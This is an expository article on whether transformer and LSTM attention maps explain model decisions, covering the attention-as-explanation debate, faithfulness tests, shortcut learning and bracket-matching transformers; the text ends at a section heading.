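# Attention Maps as Evidence of Learned Rules, and Dataset Shortcuts in Neural Networks

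## Attention weights, learned rules and dataset shortcuts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the network's answers match a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so anyone who wants to know it has to infer it. Two pieces of evidence are easy to get. One is the network's score on examples that were not in its training data. The other is an attention map, a grid showing how much each position in the input draws on every other position while the network computes. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, produce these maps as a by-product. When the score is high and the map picks out just the words that a person would have used, the network may have learned the intended rule, the one the task's designers had in mind. But the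 score and the map can look the same when it has learned something else, partly because of how attention works and partly because of how people build datasets.

### How attention works

Attention began in machine translation. Many translation networks of the early 2010s encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-size vector (a list of numbers) and produced the translation from it. They translated long sentences poorly. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed size caused the problem. Their network kept a vector for each source word. Before producing each word of the translation, it computed a weight for every source word, with the weights summing to 1, and took the weighted sum of the vectors. After training on sentences of up to 50 words, it scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human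 translations, while a comparison network without attention scored 17.82.

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) then dropped recurrence, which processed a sentence word by word. In their design, the transformer, one position gets information from another only through attention.

The calculation runs as follows. Each position (a word or a piece of a word) has a vector, and three learned matrices turn that vector into a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys settle the weights; the value vector is the content that a position hands over. Take one position that gathers information from three. The network multiplies its query with each of the three keys, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives one score per key. It divides the scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key, because very large scores make training stall. Say the results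 are 2, 1 and 0. A function named softmax now turns them into shares: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their total, 11.11. The attention weights are therefore about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is 0.67 times the first value vector, plus 0.24 times the second, plus 0.09 times the third. For all positions at once, with queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of the matrices Q, K and V and with $d_k$ for the number of entries in a key, the formula is

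$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The softmax term is the attention map, and the three weights of the example form one row of it. Each row depends only on the differences between scores, so 12, 11 and 10 would give the same row as 2, 1 and 0. The weights in each row sum to 1 even when no position in the input holds anything useful.

Each such calculation, with its own matrices, is called a head. The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each layer and had six layers in the half that reads the input, so a single sentence produces many maps. The standard version of BERT, a heavily studied language model, has 12 layers of 12 heads and so produces 144 maps per sentence.

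Two other parts of the transformer don't appear in any of these maps. The first is the residual connection, which adds a layer's output to each position's existing content instead of replacing that content, so a word can influence the output at its own position without any head attending to it. The second is the feed-forward network, which processes every position separately after each round of attention. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), these networks hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Much of the computation on the information that attention brings together happens afterwards, and the maps don't show it.

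### A weight is not a contribution

Each attention weight multiplies a value vector, and value vectors differ in length. A position with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09 to the output, while a position with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5, more than five times as long. The attention map shows only the weights, so the first position appears much darker than the second.

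This happens in BERT, whose input format puts a separator marker after each passage. Many of BERT's heads give that marker enormous weights. Earlier researchers had found this puzzling, because changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran 992 sequences from Wikipedia through BERT and measured the length of the vector each position added. The separator added little. Across all heads, the rank correlation between its weight and the length of the vector it multiplies was −0.69, so the short vectors largely cancelled the large weights. Commas, full stops and the marker that opens the input showed the same pattern more weakly. Kobayashi and colleagues take this as support for an earlier proposal that attention to the separator is a way of doing nothing, since a head has to put its attention somewhere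 and the separator is where it has the least effect. Researchers usually call such a position an attention sink.

For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and vector lengths typically stayed within about a fifth of their average, so the weights are still some guide to contribution. They are least reliable at a few kinds of position, which are the darkest columns on many maps. Correcting for length can also help. In a German-to-English transformer, Kobayashi and colleagues recovered which word translated which more accurately from the lengths of the weighted vectors than others had from the weights alone. Length is still an incomplete measure of contribution, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and later layers may not use the result.

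### What a map leaves open

People had reasons for reading attention maps as explanations. Bahdanau and colleagues showed a map for a sentence in which their network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne". The weight for "zone" fell on "Area", skipping two words, then moved back one word at a time for the next two French words, matching the words as a bilingual reader would. They read each row as showing which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word". Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and noted heads whose behaviour seemed related to grammar. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that recurrent networks had offered nothing so easy to interpret. Later work found heads that linked verbs to their objects or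 pronouns to the nouns they stood for. According to Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, visualising attention became a standard way to explain a model's behaviour, on the assumption that a large weight means an important input. Several groups attacked or defended that assumption from 2019 on. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the matter as contested and notes that the earlier studies mostly tested models that classify text, not models that generate it.

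One problem is that readers of an attention map can easily confuse three questions: where information could move, whether that information changed the answer, and what rule the model will follow on new inputs. For example, a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative might label one review positive, with the map showing a heavy weight on the word "superb".

An attention map is good evidence, within limits, of where information could move. A weight near zero means that almost nothing moved from a position through that head in that layer. A large weight means that information could move. But the column labelled "superb" may represent more than that word, because from the second layer on, that position also contains whatever earlier layers brought there from the rest of the review. Elhage and colleagues also stress that where a head takes information from is separate from what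 it takes. Two heads with identical maps can therefore move entirely different content.

Whether the information changed the answer is a causal question, and the direct way to test it is ablation, which means removing or blanking an input or part of the model to see how the answer changes. For example, one can delete "superb" from the review or disable the head. Kadem and Zheng describe two usual ways to disable a head. One sets the head's output to zero. The other replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which lowers the risk of pushing the rest of the network into states that never occur in normal use. A large change in the answer is strong evidence that the head mattered, but a small change is weaker evidence that it did not, because when two heads do the same job, removing only one may not change the answer.

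If deleting "superb" flips the label to negative, the word mattered for this review. The network might have learned something about how praise works in English, or it might count enthusiastic adjectives. Both rules fit the attention map and the ablation. Telling them apart requires reviews for which the two rules would give different labels, such as one containing "far from superb".

### Faithful and plausible explanations

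Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that people tend to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what the model's answer depended on, and plausible if it convinces people. It can have either quality without the other, and they worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the program made the prediction.

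They also explain why user studies cannot establish whether highlights show how a system reached its answer. A system could highlight random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. People would do better with those highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but the highlights would not show how the system reached any answer.

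A heat map is any picture that colours parts of the input by importance, attention maps included. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating a heat map as a claim and testing it by erasing parts of the input. Erasing the parts ranked highest should change the answer, while erasing those ranked lowest should not. The test assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which is plainly false for "not good", and Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without endorsing it. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Because every explanation simplifies, a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails, so it is more useful to know how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input.

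*ICE* (2026) reports that plausibility, measured as agreement with human judgements, was uncorrelated with measured faithfulness for three language models on e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The correlation coefficients were below 0.04 in absolute value. If this holds more widely, we can learn almost nothing about whether a map is faithful from the feeling that it "makes sense".

### Shortcuts

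Even a perfectly faithful explanation of one answer would not identify the rule a network follows across inputs. That rule depends on what the training data allowed the network to learn, and shortcuts in that data are a problem unrelated to attention.

In a toy dataset of 1,000 photographs, 500 show a cow on grass and 500 show a camel on sand. A network that goes by the shape of the animal labels all 1,000 correctly, and so does a network that ignores the animal and answers "cow" whenever there is grass. The usual safeguard is to keep some photographs, say 200, out of training and test on those. Both rules still score 100%, because the cows in the held-out photographs also stand on grass, and more photographs from the same source would not change this. Separating the rules requires a shifted test, which is built differently from the training data so that the intended rule and its rival give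 different answers. On photographs of cows at the beach and camels in a meadow, the shape rule still scores 100% and the grass rule scores zero.

An attention map also doesn't reliably show which rule the network learned. Image transformers commonly cut a photograph into patches and treat each patch as a position. Heavy weights on the patches that show the cow don't prove that the network uses the shape rule, because a patch with the cow's legs in it probably includes some grass, and after one layer any of the cow's patches may hold information from the surrounding meadow.

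A network that identifies cows by the grass around them is using a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but "fail to transfer to more challenging testing conditions". In its classification, only some possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on new data drawn in the same way. A rule that fits the training data but fails on this new data is overfitted, and an ordinary test exposes it. Shortcuts pass the ordinary test but fail on shifted data, where the intended rule still works.

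Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate shortcut learning with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to tell them apart and did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing because it had learned location. The moons were also smaller, so at least three rules would have fitted the original pictures: shape, location and the number of white pixels. A test with randomised sizes would catch a network that counts pixels but miss one that uses location. Any shifted test rules out only shortcuts that give different answers from the intended rule on that test, and somebody has to think of those shortcuts before designing the test.

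Whether a rule counts as a shortcut also depends on what people intended. The designers of the star and moon task wanted the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the correct rule and location as the shortcut. Which of the available rules a network learns depends on its architecture and training as well as on the data. A network that learns a shortcut has still learned something real, and may apply it very consistently to new inputs, though not in the way anyone wanted. Geirhos and colleagues recommend never crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain the result. This puts the burden of proof on the claim of high-level ability, but a high score on data similar to the training set is equally consistent with the intended rule, which some networks do learn.

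The best-known example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof in 1904. His owner sincerely believed that he could calculate. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse read number cards correctly 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number, and 8% of the time when nobody present did. Questioners involuntarily jerked their heads very slightly at the right tap, and Hans used this as his cue to stop. When Pfungst asked him for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

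The experiments with uninformed questioners were a shifted test, since they separated the right answer from the cue that normally came with it. They showed that Hans was not reading the numbers. Pfungst also ran what amounts to an ablation. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the trials when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not, which showed that he needed to see the person asking. Finding out what he was looking for took close observation of the questioners.

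## Text classifiers whose attention can change while the answer stays the same

The dispute over whether attention explains a model's answers started with small text classifiers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reported that they could often replace a classifier's attention weights with completely different ones and still get the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied the same year that this result did not justify Jain and Wallace's title. Both pairs of researchers used the same kind of network and largely the same data, so we can tell what they disagreed about, which was less than the titles suggest.

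### The classifier and the two tests

The network is simpler than a transformer. Its main part is a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and updates a vector at each word. One LSTM reads forwards and another reads backwards, and the network joins their vectors at each word to form that word's hidden state. A single attention layer gives every hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states. A final layer turns the sum into an answer, such as the probability that a film review is positive.

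Each text therefore has one row of weights, one per word, which makes a readable heat map. But the weights apply to hidden states, and the LSTMs have already mixed information from the whole text into those states, much as a transformer's earlier layers do.

Jain and Wallace trained such networks on film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects, hospital discharge notes, question-answering data and sentence pairs. They reasoned that weights that faithfully explain an answer should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and that very different weights should produce a different answer. If the answer stays the same, the alternative heat map would seem to explain it as well as the original does.

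For the agreement test, Jain and Wallace used two measures of a word's importance. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output when the word is deleted. Gradient importance is the rate at which the output changes when the word's input changes very slightly, which they calculated with the attention weights held fixed. They used Kendall's tau to compare each measure's ranking of the words with the ranking by attention weight. Tau is the number of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs in the text. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings score about 0.

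On SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the average tau between attention and gradients was about 0.4, so the two rankings agreed on roughly 70% of word pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. On 20 Newsgroups, where the task was to tell baseball posts from hockey posts, tau was about 0.1, or 55% of pairs. Tau between attention and leave-one-out importance was similar, at 0.34 and 0.33 for the two SST classes and 0.05 and 0.14 for the two 20 Newsgroups classes.

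Jain and Wallace also tried a much simpler encoder, which processes each word separately, so that only the attention-weighted average combines them. With this encoder, tau between attention and gradients rose to 0.69 on SST and about 0.65 on 20 Newsgroups. They suspected that tau was lower with the LSTM because it mixes information between words before attention is applied.

Kendall's tau has a weakness here because many of the pairs it compares are of words that hardly matter, and their order is close to noise. An average review in IMDb, a larger collection of film reviews, has 179 words and so almost 16,000 pairs. Jain and Wallace conceded this, but pointed out that the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out importance. Those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, except on the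 sentence pairs. This is a fairly good answer, but it doesn't show whether attention picks out the same top few words as the other measures, and those are the words most readers of a heat map look at.

### The same answer from different weights

The other test is better known. In one review from the data, the reviewer complains about wanting to leave the cinema after 15 minutes and concludes "what a waste of time". The network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heat map made "waste" look largely responsible. Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states and final layer fixed, searched for other attention weights, and found a set that emphasized "was" and also gave 0.01. Even shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

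The algebra of the final layer shows how this can happen. Write $h_t$ for the hidden state at word $t$, $\alpha_t$ for its attention weight, $\theta$ for the final layer's parameters and $\sigma$ for the function that turns a score into a probability. Everything inside $\sigma$ is linear, so

$$\hat{y}=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t)\Big)$$

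Each position has its own score, $\theta\cdot h_t$, and the answer depends only on the weighted average of these scores. Suppose the LSTMs have spread the negative sentiment over the whole review, so that "waste" scores −5, "was" scores −4.6, and all other words lie between −5 and −4.2. Then every set of weights gives a probability between 0.007 and 0.015. With the averaging encoder, "was" has the same score in every review, presumably near 0, so moving all the weight from "waste" to "was" would raise the probability to about 0.5.

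Jain and Wallace ran both procedures on all their datasets. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For the search, they used an optimiser to find weights as far as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights close to this maximum distance from the originals, often even when the original weights were concentrated on one word.

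The one clear exception was when the network predicted from a discharge note that a patient had diabetes. Shuffling the attention weights then changed the output a lot, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace think that a few words in such notes reveal the diagnosis and that the prediction drops when those words get little attention.

The shuffling experiment intervenes on the attention layer. If the output barely changes, the answer for that text did not depend on which positions got the large weights. But the word "waste" may still have been important, because the hidden state at "was" may contain the information that "waste" appeared. For this reason, Jain and Wallace's remark that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible seems hasty. Only the leave-one-out test directly measures the word's effect, because it deletes the word before the LSTMs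 read it.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing and left them alone. Their objections concern the alternative weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether these tasks need attention at all. They trained a version of each network that always gave every position equal weight, and compared its F1 score with that of the original. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a network's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. On AG News, where the task is to tell world news from business news, F1 fell from 0.964 with learned attention to 0.960 with equal weights. On 20 Newsgroups it fell from 0.942 to 0.934. If equal weights do this well, it is no surprise that shuffled weights do too, so they dropped both datasets as useless for settling the question. F1 fell more on the diabetes notes, from 0.775 to 0.706,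 and on notes about types of anemia, from 0.938 to 0.899. The drops on IMDb (0.902 to 0.879) and SST (0.831 to 0.822) were in between.

This objection is a good reason to set aside the dataset with the most striking correlation result, but not the others. On IMDb and the diabetes notes, where attention does contribute something, Jain and Wallace's tau between attention and gradients was still only 0.37 to 0.47.

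Jain and Wallace also did not show how much attention weights normally vary between training runs. Training starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks per dataset that differed only in these starting values (the random seed) and compared their attention weights. The weights were stable on SST but varied a great deal on discharge notes for patients without diabetes, so distant weights found by a search on those notes are not unusual.

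But this result can also count against attention maps as explanations. If retraining the same classifier yields a different heat map and nearly the same predictions, the map seems a poor guide to why a note got its label, unless each network relies on different words. Jain and Wiegreffe later gave a joint talk about the dispute. Their slides, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), include high variation between seeds as a possible argument against treating the weights as faithful.

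Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection was that Jain and Wallace treated the attention weights as separate from the network that computes them. A trained attention layer computes its weights from parameters that were trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace's search bypassed these parameters and chose new weights for each text separately. For an average IMDb review, it could adjust about 179 weights and had to preserve only one output. Perhaps no actual network would produce such weights on every text.

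So they tried to train one. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, was for each text

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original network and $a$ the new one, the adversary. The first term is the difference between their predictions. The second measures how far apart their attention weights are, and its minus sign rewards distance. The number $\lambda$ sets how much change in the predictions the training will accept for more distant attention.

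On IMDb, one adversary trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter reached an average distance of 0.615 from the original model's attention, out of a possible 0.69, while its predictions differed by only 0.022 on average. Its F1 was 0.905, as good as the original's. On SST, the distance could grow with almost no effect on the predictions. Attention was harder to manipulate on the diabetes data, where F1 was still 0.775 at a distance of 0.409 but fell to 0.690 at 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but add that the text-by-text search had exaggerated the effect considerably. For a review with the phrase "brilliant and moving performances", that search moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, while their trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each.

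### Using the weights in another network

Their last experiment asks whether the weights contain information about words that is useful outside the original network. They built a diagnostic network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours and then averages the results, and they imposed the averaging weights from outside. If the LSTM's attention marks informative words, this simple network should do better with those weights than without them. These are the resulting F1 scores:

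| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights the simple network learned itself | Original LSTM's weights | Adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

On all four datasets, the original LSTM's weights beat both equal weights and the weights that the simple network learned. The adversary's weights did much worse, except on the anemia notes, where they tied with the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the tie to the data, which are mostly positive examples with a handful of indicative words that an adversary can hardly avoid. The adversary's attention had also stayed closer to the original on the anemia notes than on the other datasets.

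The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training produces meaningful attention weights. A network that never saw the LSTM's hidden states could use these weights to find informative words, which would not be possible if the weights were arbitrary. But a word can be informative about the label even if this LSTM did not rely on it. On IMDb, the adversary's LSTM scored 0.905, but its attention weights lowered the diagnostic network's score to 0.700, well below the score with equal weights. So a classifier can be as accurate as the original even when its heat map points away from the useful words.

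### What each side established

Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation is. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that people use attention as one of possibly several explanations, so the existence of another set of weights doesn't refute the first. If the aim is plausibility, they are right that Jain and Wallace's experiments are irrelevant and that one would have to ask people what they find plausible. They grant that the demand for weights that cannot vary freely is well defined when the aim is faithfulness, which is why they trained adversaries.

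In the slides of the joint talk, Jain's side accepts that tests should vary the whole attention model, and that an answer can have several valid causes. It then asks whether attention shows which of those causes the model relied on. None of the four experiments in the reply addresses this, since they measure how necessary, stable and informative the weights are.

Jain and Wallace seem to have established that, in LSTM classifiers, different attention weights can often give the same answer, and that the weights rank words rather differently from methods that test the output's sensitivity to each word. Their title is broader than this result, which depended heavily on the encoder and the dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter established that the most extreme alternative weights were partly a product of the search method, and that normally trained attention carries information about words. They did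 not show that a heat map faithfully explains a single answer. By 2023 Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTMs can be faithful under certain conditions, and that no single answer holds for all models and tasks. Developers can also train a model so that its attention hides an input it uses.

### Erasing hidden states

Even if a hidden state doesn't stand for its word, the weights might still rank the hidden states correctly. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested this weaker claim in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They set some of the attention weights to zero, scaled up the others so that they summed to 1 again, and reran only the classification layer. Their networks sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and reviews of films, products and businesses by rating, with five or ten possible labels. In the main design, attention first combines the words of each sentence and then the sentences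 of the document, and the weights they set to zero were those on the sentences.

Removing one sentence at a time gave some evidence that attention weights indicate which sentences affect the label. In about 8 to 12% of documents, depending on the dataset, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the label while removing a random sentence did not. The reverse happened in only 1 to 3%. But in 84 to 90% of documents neither removal changed the label, although the documents typically had ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith think this is because several sentences often carry the same signal. For example, a question about sport may mention sport repeatedly, so no single sentence is necessary.

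Serrano and Smith therefore removed hidden states one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by gradients, here the sensitivity of the decision to each attention weight, often did much better. In every model with an encoder, the documents where the gradient ranking changed the label sooner outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. This comparison works even if gradients are not a true measure of importance, because if any other order regularly finds a smaller set whose removal changes the label, attention has failed to rank the decisive states first.

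The encoder also affected these results. In networks that applied attention directly to hundreds of words after a recurrent encoder, the researchers often had to remove a very large share of the hidden states before the label changed. They had to remove far fewer with an encoder that mixed only neighbouring words, and fewer still with no encoder, where attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results with the averaging encoder. The mixing of information before the attention layer is therefore the best single explanation of why these heat maps are misleading, but probably not the whole one, since multiplying attention by the gradient often produced a better ranking even without an encoder.

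Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, found more support for attention as an explanation in the network from the 2019 dispute. This was a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention, in which a small network computes the scores. They ranked hidden states by attention weight and estimated how much information the states at each rank contained about the model's output. Higher-ranked states tended to contain more, but the order became unreliable where weights were nearly equal. However, this is a pattern across a whole test set, and a state can contain information about the output without influencing it. In the imagined review above, where the LSTMs had spread the verdict across all the hidden states, every state would be highly informative and none would be necessary.

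### What the formula leaves out

Most of this evidence came from experiments, so it might depend on the particular datasets. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) instead derived formulas for a small transformer-like classifier with one layer of several heads. They compared its attention weights with gradients and with LIME, a perturbation method. LIME repeatedly replaces random sets of words with a placeholder, records the outputs, and fits a linear model to them. The model's coefficients are the explanation.

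With one head, the output is the sum over all words of $\alpha_t\,W_\ell v_t$, where $v_t$ is the word's value vector and $W_\ell$ the final layer. For long texts without repeated words, the LIME coefficient of word $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\,W_\ell\left(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha_{h,t}v_{h,t}\right)$$

where the terms with $h$ belong to the placeholder at the same position. LIME thus compares what the word contributes to the output with what a blank would contribute. A heat map of $\alpha_t$ thus omits the final layer as well as the value vector. If $W_\ell v_t$ is negative, a large weight counts against the positive label. Attention weights are never negative, so the map cannot distinguish a word that speaks for the answer from one that speaks against it.

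In Lopardo and colleagues' example, a classifier judged the sentiment of a text containing "questionable" and "popular". Every method gave "questionable" high importance, but only LIME and one of the gradient methods marked its contribution as negative. Unlike all the other methods, the attention weights ranked "popular" first, whether they were averaged over the heads or taken at their maximum.

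The gradient formula helps to explain the earlier correlations. For one head, with $e_t$ for the word's input vector, $q$ for the query, $W_v$ and $W_k$ for the value and key matrices, $d$ for the number of entries in a key and $\bar{v}$ for the attention-weighted average of the value vectors, it is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f=\alpha_t\left[W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell(v_t-\bar{v})\,W_k^{\top}q\right]$$

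The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the content that the position contributes. The second is the effect of changing how much attention the position gets. The attention weight multiplies both terms, so this kind of network will always produce some correlation between attention and gradients. The same is true of Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, where each word affects the output only through its own weighted state, so part of the high tau for that encoder must come from the multiplication. In an LSTM, a word also affects the output through all the other hidden states, each with its own weight, so the gradient is no longer simply proportional to the word's own attention weight.

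Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient and perturbation methods give more useful insights than attention weights alone. The formulas for their model support this at least in part, because attention weights leave out parts of the calculation that the answer depends on. The model has no residual connections or feed-forward network, and they warn that the analysis may not apply directly to deeper models. Gradient methods and LIME also disagree with each other, so disagreement with attention doesn't by itself show which method is right. Other theoretical work, on matching brackets, found that very different attention patterns can solve the same task.

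### Current language models

The 2019 classifier had one attention layer, one head and one row of weights. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, 40 layers and 40 heads has 160,000 such rows for an input of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Making a single heat map requires choosing among these rows or combining them, and methods for combining attention across layers have their own problems. Their slides describe attention as no longer very useful for explaining individual answers, but still important for studying the mechanisms inside transformers.

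Raw attention has a mixed record in recent tests, which is better than the 2019 titles might suggest. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compared attention weights from only the last layer with gradient methods, perturbation methods and random scores on Llama and Mistral models. Their tests randomly blank out words, with probabilities that depend on the importance scores. The sufficiency test tends to keep high-scoring words, so the output should change little if the scores are faithful. The comprehensiveness test tends to remove those words, so the output should change a lot.

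Huang and Chan first had to fix the measure of faithfulness. In an earlier version, methods that gave higher scores on average also kept more words, which made them look more faithful than they were. On IMDb, random scores kept about 80 words on average and attention kept about 17, so random scores did better on the sufficiency test, 0.132 to 0.052. The new version rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words, then averages the results over many shares.

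With this correction, attention clearly beat random scores on sufficiency. Averaged over five datasets, it scored 0.493 on the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, against 0.427 for random scores and 0.505 for the best method. On the Llama model with 70 billion parameters, attention was the best method, at 0.619. On comprehensiveness, attention also beat random scores on the smaller model when averaged over four of the datasets, by about 0.57 to 0.50. Its average over all five was slightly lower than that of random scores, 0.768 against 0.779, because of unusually large values on the fifth, a dataset of yes/no questions. On the larger model, attention ranked second on comprehensiveness, just behind Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention with gradients.

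In another version of the test, Huang and Chan stored the attention maps from the original input and reused them while blanking out words, so that the model could not redirect its attention. Several gradient methods then consistently outperformed raw attention on sufficiency. From this, they infer that some words with high attention have little effect on the output, as one would expect if value vectors matter as much as attention weights. The rankings of the methods changed with the model, dataset and test, and most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words were kept. These results therefore only weakly support any heat map of a language model's input, whether or not it comes from attention.

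Two other studies suggest that attention weights explain a model's predictions better when combined with other information than when used alone. *Contribution Weights* (2026) adjusts each attention weight for the length and direction of the vector it multiplies. The researchers removed increasing numbers of tokens from the input and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. The adjusted weights identified important tokens better than raw attention did at every removal rate, on every model and dataset tested. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses ablations, in which parts of the input are removed, to learn how much each head's attention weights should count. It predicted the effects of these removals about as well as methods that need far more computation.

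Speed is a large part of attention's appeal. On the smaller Llama model, Huang and Chan found that reading the attention weights took 0.31 seconds per film review, while blanking out tokens one at a time took 45 seconds.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares language models with one another. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement between the models about which deletions mattered fell from 0.451 to 0.168, while agreement between their attention hardly changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, concludes from the 2019 dispute that a model's output does not uniquely determine its attention.

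## Bracket matching: many attention patterns for one rule

Bracket matching has an exact rule, and small transformers trained on it in the ordinary way end up with very different attention maps. With the text classifiers, researchers had to search for other attention weights, or train a network to produce them, to change the attention while keeping the answers. It was also unclear exactly which rule a classifier should follow when it labels a review as positive.

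### The task and the stack

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and no two pairs cross. For example, "[()]" is balanced and "([)]" is not. For a given number of bracket types, the balanced strings form a Dyck language. Researchers use Dyck languages as a simple model of the nesting in sentences and computer code. A network reads the string from left to right and predicts the next symbol. At most one type of closing bracket is allowed at any point, so the network's predictions of closing brackets show whether it follows the rule. Opening brackets are less informative because they can come almost anywhere.

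The usual method keeps a stack, a list that changes only at its top. An opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and a closing bracket removes the top item. Whatever is then on top is the most recent bracket still open, and the next closing bracket must match it. The number of items on the stack is the depth. For the string "([])", the method goes as follows:

| Symbol read | Stack afterwards | Stack-like attention goes to | Closing bracket allowed next |
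|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | the symbol itself | ) |
| [ | ( [ | the symbol itself | ] |
| ] | ( | the first bracket | ) |
| ) | empty | a starting symbol placed before the string | none |

In the third row, the network has just read "]", but the next closing bracket has to be ")", so it needs information from the first bracket.

### Stack-like attention

In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) found that trained transformers produced the pattern in the table's third column. Their networks had two layers with four heads each, and the training strings had up to 50 symbols. For closing brackets that left another bracket open, they checked whether at least one second-layer head gave its largest weight to the correct bracket. At the lengths seen in training, at least one head always did. They concluded that the network "performs computations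 similar to a stack automaton".

In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021), Yao, Peng and colleagues then proved that two layers are enough to work this way if the depth is limited. They consider a limit realistic because clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep in natural language. In their construction, the first layer computes the depth at each position, and the second uses the depths to find the most recent open bracket.

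This shows that a transformer can imitate a stack, but not every accurate transformer does. Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained networks without the starting symbol. With two bracket types, such a network was almost perfectly accurate on strings of 40 to 50 symbols, but its maps almost never passed the test. On strings of 76 to 100 symbols, it got 14.5% entirely right, compared with 93.3% for the network with the starting symbol. In these experiments, stack-like attention therefore accompanied better performance on longer strings, but a network could score highly at the training lengths without it.

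### Why a matched pair has to cancel

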